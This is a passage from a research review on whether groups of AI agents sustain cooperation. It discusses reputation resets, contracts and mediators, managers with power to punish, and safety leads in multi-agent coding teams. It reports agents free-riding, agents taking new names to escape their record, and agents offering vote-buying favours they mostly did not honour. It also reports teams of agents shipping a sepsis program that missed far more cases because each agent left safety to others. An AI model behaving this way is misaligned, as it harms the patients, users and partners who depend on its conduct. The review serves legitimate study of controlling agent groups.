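People in Cinyabuguma's experiment couldn't escape their record, because each kept the same letter all game. An AI agent that loses its reputation may be able to return minutes later under a new name. A group can make that unprofitable by keeping newcomers waiting. In the four-player game, a free-rider among full contributors earns 44 tokens a round, a contributor earns 32, and someone with no group keeps 20. If a free-rider goes undetected for *d* rounds and then has to wait *w* rounds before another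 group accepts it, free-riding pays less than contributing when

> (44*d* + 20*w*) / (*d* + *w*) < 32, which means *w* > *d*

The wait has to be longer than the time it takes to catch a free-rider. Honest newcomers lose as much as free-riders do, 12 tokens for every round they wait. Some models already put newcomers at a similar disadvantage without being instructed to. When agents running on 11 of Chen's models divided points between an established member and a newcomer, they gave the established member about 9 and the newcomer about 1.

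An owner who runs several copies of an agent can use their votes to control who is expelled. Under Cinyabuguma's rule, an owner who ran eight of the sixteen agents could expel anyone, and in Feinberg's groups two copies would be enough. Zhu and colleagues' test with two colluding liars is reassuring about gossip, which agents can check against their own experience, but dishonest votes still count. To prevent this, a group would need to count votes by owner rather than by agent.

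A changed prompt is harder to notice, because the agent's name and model can stay the same. In Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk game, adding one instruction about cash made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stop giving, so their partners could not have relied on a record earned under the old instructions.

Attaching the record to the owner would cover new names, copies and new prompts. But Chen's results suggest that an owner could still run many honest agents and one defector without losing much of its reputation, because one member's cheating barely changed how agents treated others with the same label. To prevent this, the group would have to hold the owner responsible for each agent's conduct, for instance by taking a deposit and keeping it if any of the agents defects.

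### Excluding an AI from a group with people

If people can choose their partners, they may exclude AI agents just for being AI, much as the people in Harrell and Traeger's ring gave less to bots that weren't free-riding. This would protect people from AI free-riders but also keep them from working with cooperative AI agents. Publishing each member's contributions could help people judge partners by what they contribute rather than by whether they are AI.

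Removing the AI may not undo its effects at once. People can carry their reaction to a defector over to their next partner, as Harrell and Traeger's participants did, and agents with a long record still see the defection after the defector has gone. The group could start a new record once the defector is removed. This would be similar to the invented history that Liu and colleagues gave their agents, except that the new record would be true.

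## Can contracts, assigned roles or steady cooperators hold a group together?

In an experiment that compared four arrangements, contracts raised cooperation among AI agents more than mediators, repeated play or reputation did. Steady cooperators, managers and safety leads have also helped groups of agents. None of these depends on ordinary members paying to punish a free-rider or leaving the group. But most need someone with the authority to bind a member that refuses to comply, and few of the experiments included a member that refused.

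### How a mediator or a contract changes the best choice

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators and contracts on models that nearly always defected when they played a dilemma only once. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing.

A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. A contract moves points between players according to what they did. Suppose each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other, so the transfers cancel out if both cooperate. The table shows what a player earns.

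| Rules | Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Cooperate | 2 | 0 | – |
| Neither | Defect | 3 | 1 | – |
| Mediator | Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediator | Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediator | Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Contract | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | – |
| Contract | Defect | 1 | 1 | – |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the partner delegates too. The contract gives a stronger incentive, because it makes cooperating earn more than defecting whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect.

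Both arrangements can still fail if everyone expects them to. A player gains nothing by delegating or signing if it thinks the other won't, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains stable under every arrangement they tested.

### One member that won't sign

In the four-player public goods game, a contract could require anyone who gives nothing to pay 15 tokens, split among the other three. With one free-rider, all four players would then end with 29 tokens, instead of the 32 they would each have if everyone contributed. Unlike a fine from peers, this payment doesn't reduce the group's total. If the contract set the payment at 24 tokens, the contributors would each end with 32, as if the free-rider had contributed, and the free-rider would end with 20.

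The contract therefore protects contributors even from a member that signs and then defects, as long as somebody can collect the payment. A member that refuses to sign is a bigger problem. In *CoopEval*, a contract took effect only if every player signed it. A selfish player has good reason to sign, because without the contract probably nobody would give. But a member that ignores its own earnings can block the contract for everyone.

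The group could drop the requirement that everyone signs. If three players sign a contract to contribute and one player free-rides, the three earn 24 tokens each, more than the 20 they would earn if they all stopped contributing. Two contributors would earn only 16 each, so the smallest contract worth signing has three members. However, the player who stays out of that contract earns 44 tokens, so a selfish player would stay out too.

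A mediator faces the same choice. If it contributes only when all four players delegate, a selfish player will delegate, but one stubborn player can leave everyone with 20 tokens. If it also contributes when three delegate, the group can keep cooperating despite a stubborn player, but a selfish one will take advantage. Whoever controls entry to the group can avoid this problem by making the contract a condition of joining.

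### What the models did

Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points. The agents proposed mediators or contracts, voted on them and then played under the winning proposal. The table averages results from four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and a pricing game in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. A score of 0% means agents earned as much as they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned as much as they would if everyone cooperated.

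| Arrangement | All six | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 11% | 9% | 13% | 14% | −13% | 9% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 62% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 50% | 54% |
| Reputation, partners' own records | 32% | 38% | 28% | 20% | 33% | 34% | 40% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 23% | 27% | 15% | 9% | 28% | 26% | 32% |
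| Mediator | 70% | 86% | 87% | 85% | 76% | 24% | 58% |
| Contract | 80% | 56% | 106% | 114% | 83% | 45% | 78% |

Mediators and repeated play did much worse in groups of three than in groups of two, which the averages don't show. Mediators fell from 83% in the two-player prisoner's dilemma to 47% in the three-player public goods game, and repeated play fell from 77% to 33%. Contracts reached 84% in the two-player game and 88% in the three-player game.

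Mediators probably did worse with three players because more agents had to delegate. If each agent delegates 80% of the time, two agents both delegate in 64% of games, and three all delegate in 51%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that won the vote. Some of the mediators proposed for this game were also badly designed, especially those from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. By contrast, 94% of the contracts proposed for it made contributing the best choice.

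A contract can secure cooperation and still divide the gains badly. A score above 100% means that an agent gained at the others' expense. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points and Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point Claude would have earned if everyone had defected. Claude's average has a very wide margin of error, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

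Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Under repeated play, mediators and contracts, cooperation rose to between 90% and 100%. Without them, cooperation started low and mostly disappeared. An operator who keeps only the highest-earning models could therefore strengthen cooperation or destroy it, depending on the rules.

All these results assume perfect enforcement. The software made every payment and played every delegated move, so no agent could break an agreement.

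### Members that always contribute

A group can keep cooperating without enforcement if some members always contribute. In the earlier calculation, one such member kept two perfect matchers contributing half their full amount despite a permanent defector.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested steady contributors in groups of ten. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In each of ten rounds, each agent decided what share of its current wealth to contribute, at a return of 0.3. In some groups, one or two members were programs that always gave everything.

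Without these programs, agents started by giving about 55% of their wealth, and that share fell by about 3.1 percentage points a round. With one program, it fell by only 0.2 points a round, and with two, it rose by about 1.2 points a round. Showing agents each member's contribution, instead of only the average, helped about as much as adding one program.

These figures probably describe DeepSeek-V3 best, because it was the baseline in the analysis. Gemini's trend was 4.4 points per round higher, which suggests its contributions would have risen even without a steady contributor.

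Hu and colleagues also asked agents what they expected the others to give. Agents gave less relative to their expectations when the group contained steady contributors, which Hu and colleagues interpret as free-riding. Some of this drop would appear even if agents didn't cut their contributions. If ordinary agents give half their wealth, two programs that give everything raise the average that each agent faces from 50% to 61%. An agent that expected 61% and kept giving 50% would count as a free-rider.

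After the tenth round, the researchers had each agent play a single round with "9 new strangers", keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the first game. Agents that had played with steady contributors generally gave no more than agents that hadn't. The model mattered much more. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 of 10 tokens, Gemini gave a lot more and GPT-4.1 gave very little. GPT-4.1 gave more after playing in a group with two steady contributors where it could see individual contributions, but the experiment tested so many combinations that this could be chance.

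So the agents' habit of giving didn't carry over to a new group. The test also took away the other members, the record of their contributions and any future rounds, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen in the old group if only the steady contributors left. Removing them halfway through a game would better test whether their effect lasts.

Adding a steady contributor requires no authority over the group, but its owner loses tokens by doing so. For each token the contributor gives, the owner gets back 0.3 and the other nine members get 2.7 between them. A defector would receive the same share as any other member, but none of these groups contained a permanent defector.

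### A manager with the power to punish

A group can also put one member in charge of punishment. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, only the manager saw what each of the five agents had contributed. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent took 3 tokens from an agent or gave it 3.

An agent in this game gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20, so the manager must spend 5 tokens per free-rider to make free-riding unprofitable. The manager's punishment budget is enough for two free-riders but not three, unless it also uses rewards. The tokens come out of the manager's own earnings, so a selfish manager has a reason to do nothing.

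The best evidence that a manager helps comes from the groups of five different models, because these groups could talk with or without a manager. Agents contributed something in 99% to 100% of cases under an elected manager, and less often without one whenever Qwen was present.

In another test, a permanent manager running on one model supervised four agents running on another. Qwen agents contributed something 91% to 95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managers, but cooperated at most 76% of the time under a Qwen manager. The manager's model therefore seems to matter when the workers are inclined to defect, although Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on the workers' model rather than the manager's. The managers in this test never punished or rewarded anyone, so the threat of punishment or the conversation must have been enough to keep the workers cooperating.

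Willing workers also gave less under a poor manager. Claude agents contributed an average of 10 tokens when Qwen was the manager and 19.9 when Grok was. Each pairing had only two runs, so these figures are rough.

Groups could vote out a manager that defected, but they rarely did. Groups of identical agents kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 44 of 48. Many of these groups were already cooperating and had little reason to change. The challengers also split the vote, so a manager could win without a majority.

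Paying the manager 5 tokens a round made elections more corrupt. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents began to offer private favours for votes, which they hadn't done without the salary, and Qwen's offers more than doubled. Agents honoured only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace.

To deal with an agent that ignores fines, the manager would need the power to remove it or to take its contribution directly.

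### Making one agent responsible

Work can also go undone when nobody gains from neglecting it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

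With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

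Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Each programmer had to write one module, and many treated problems elsewhere as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They tried several remedies on the sepsis task and estimated how much of each remedy's effect came from getting agents to test, notice and fix problems.

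| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share of the gain due to more testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead and document | +31.8 points | 62% |

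The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was told to make sure the whole program was safe and could change any file. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. Neither did having agents review one another's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made the programmers more cautious without making them check more.

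The explanation is less certain than the benefit. A Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested or noticed anything, and it had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. But a lead and a document together brought teams in that task within a few points of a single agent, except with Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained.

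None of the agents in these teams was trying to defect. A safety lead could repair a defector's module, but the defector could undo the repair, because the other programmers could also edit the shared files. To prevent that, whoever runs the team would have to let only the lead approve the final version, and the group would then depend on the lead not being the defector.

### Agents that work for different people

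Appointing a lead is harder when each agent has a different user, as in Paliskara and colleagues' four settings. A single agent serving everyone had a smaller advantage over teams in code repairs than in the shared research budget. Claude Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best possible repair value, and the single agent 92%. With shared food orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as teams did. Using one agent leaves no other agents to defect, but every user has to trust it to treat their request fairly.

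Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a lead to the group of separate agents. For the research budget, the lead had no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Teams of every size did better with either kind of lead than without one. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did even better than the single agent.

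Advice was enough here because the agents were willing to follow it. A defector could ignore an adviser and keep spending the shared budget, but it couldn't start a job if only the lead had the tools to do so.

A lead wasn't always necessary. Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority for code repairs did about as well without one. At the clinic, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller, such as a relative. The single agent's success rate was 84.3%.

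Appointing a lead agent made almost no difference to shared orders. The researchers reran orders in which Opus 5 teams had ignored a user's request. The teams honoured 47% of these requests when only the lead could check out, and 46% when the setup was unchanged. The problem was that agents often checked out before reading one another's messages. When the software blocked checkout until an agent had read them, the teams honoured 73% of the requests. A defector couldn't skip reading the messages, but it could still ignore a request.

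Paliskara and colleagues warn that many shared workspaces will have no lead. One user can't normally give orders to another user's agent, and the users may disagree about who should be in charge. The company or institution that runs the shared budget, calendar or code base can still limit what each agent does there. It could also enforce a contract by using a user's deposit to compensate the others if that user's agent took more than its share.
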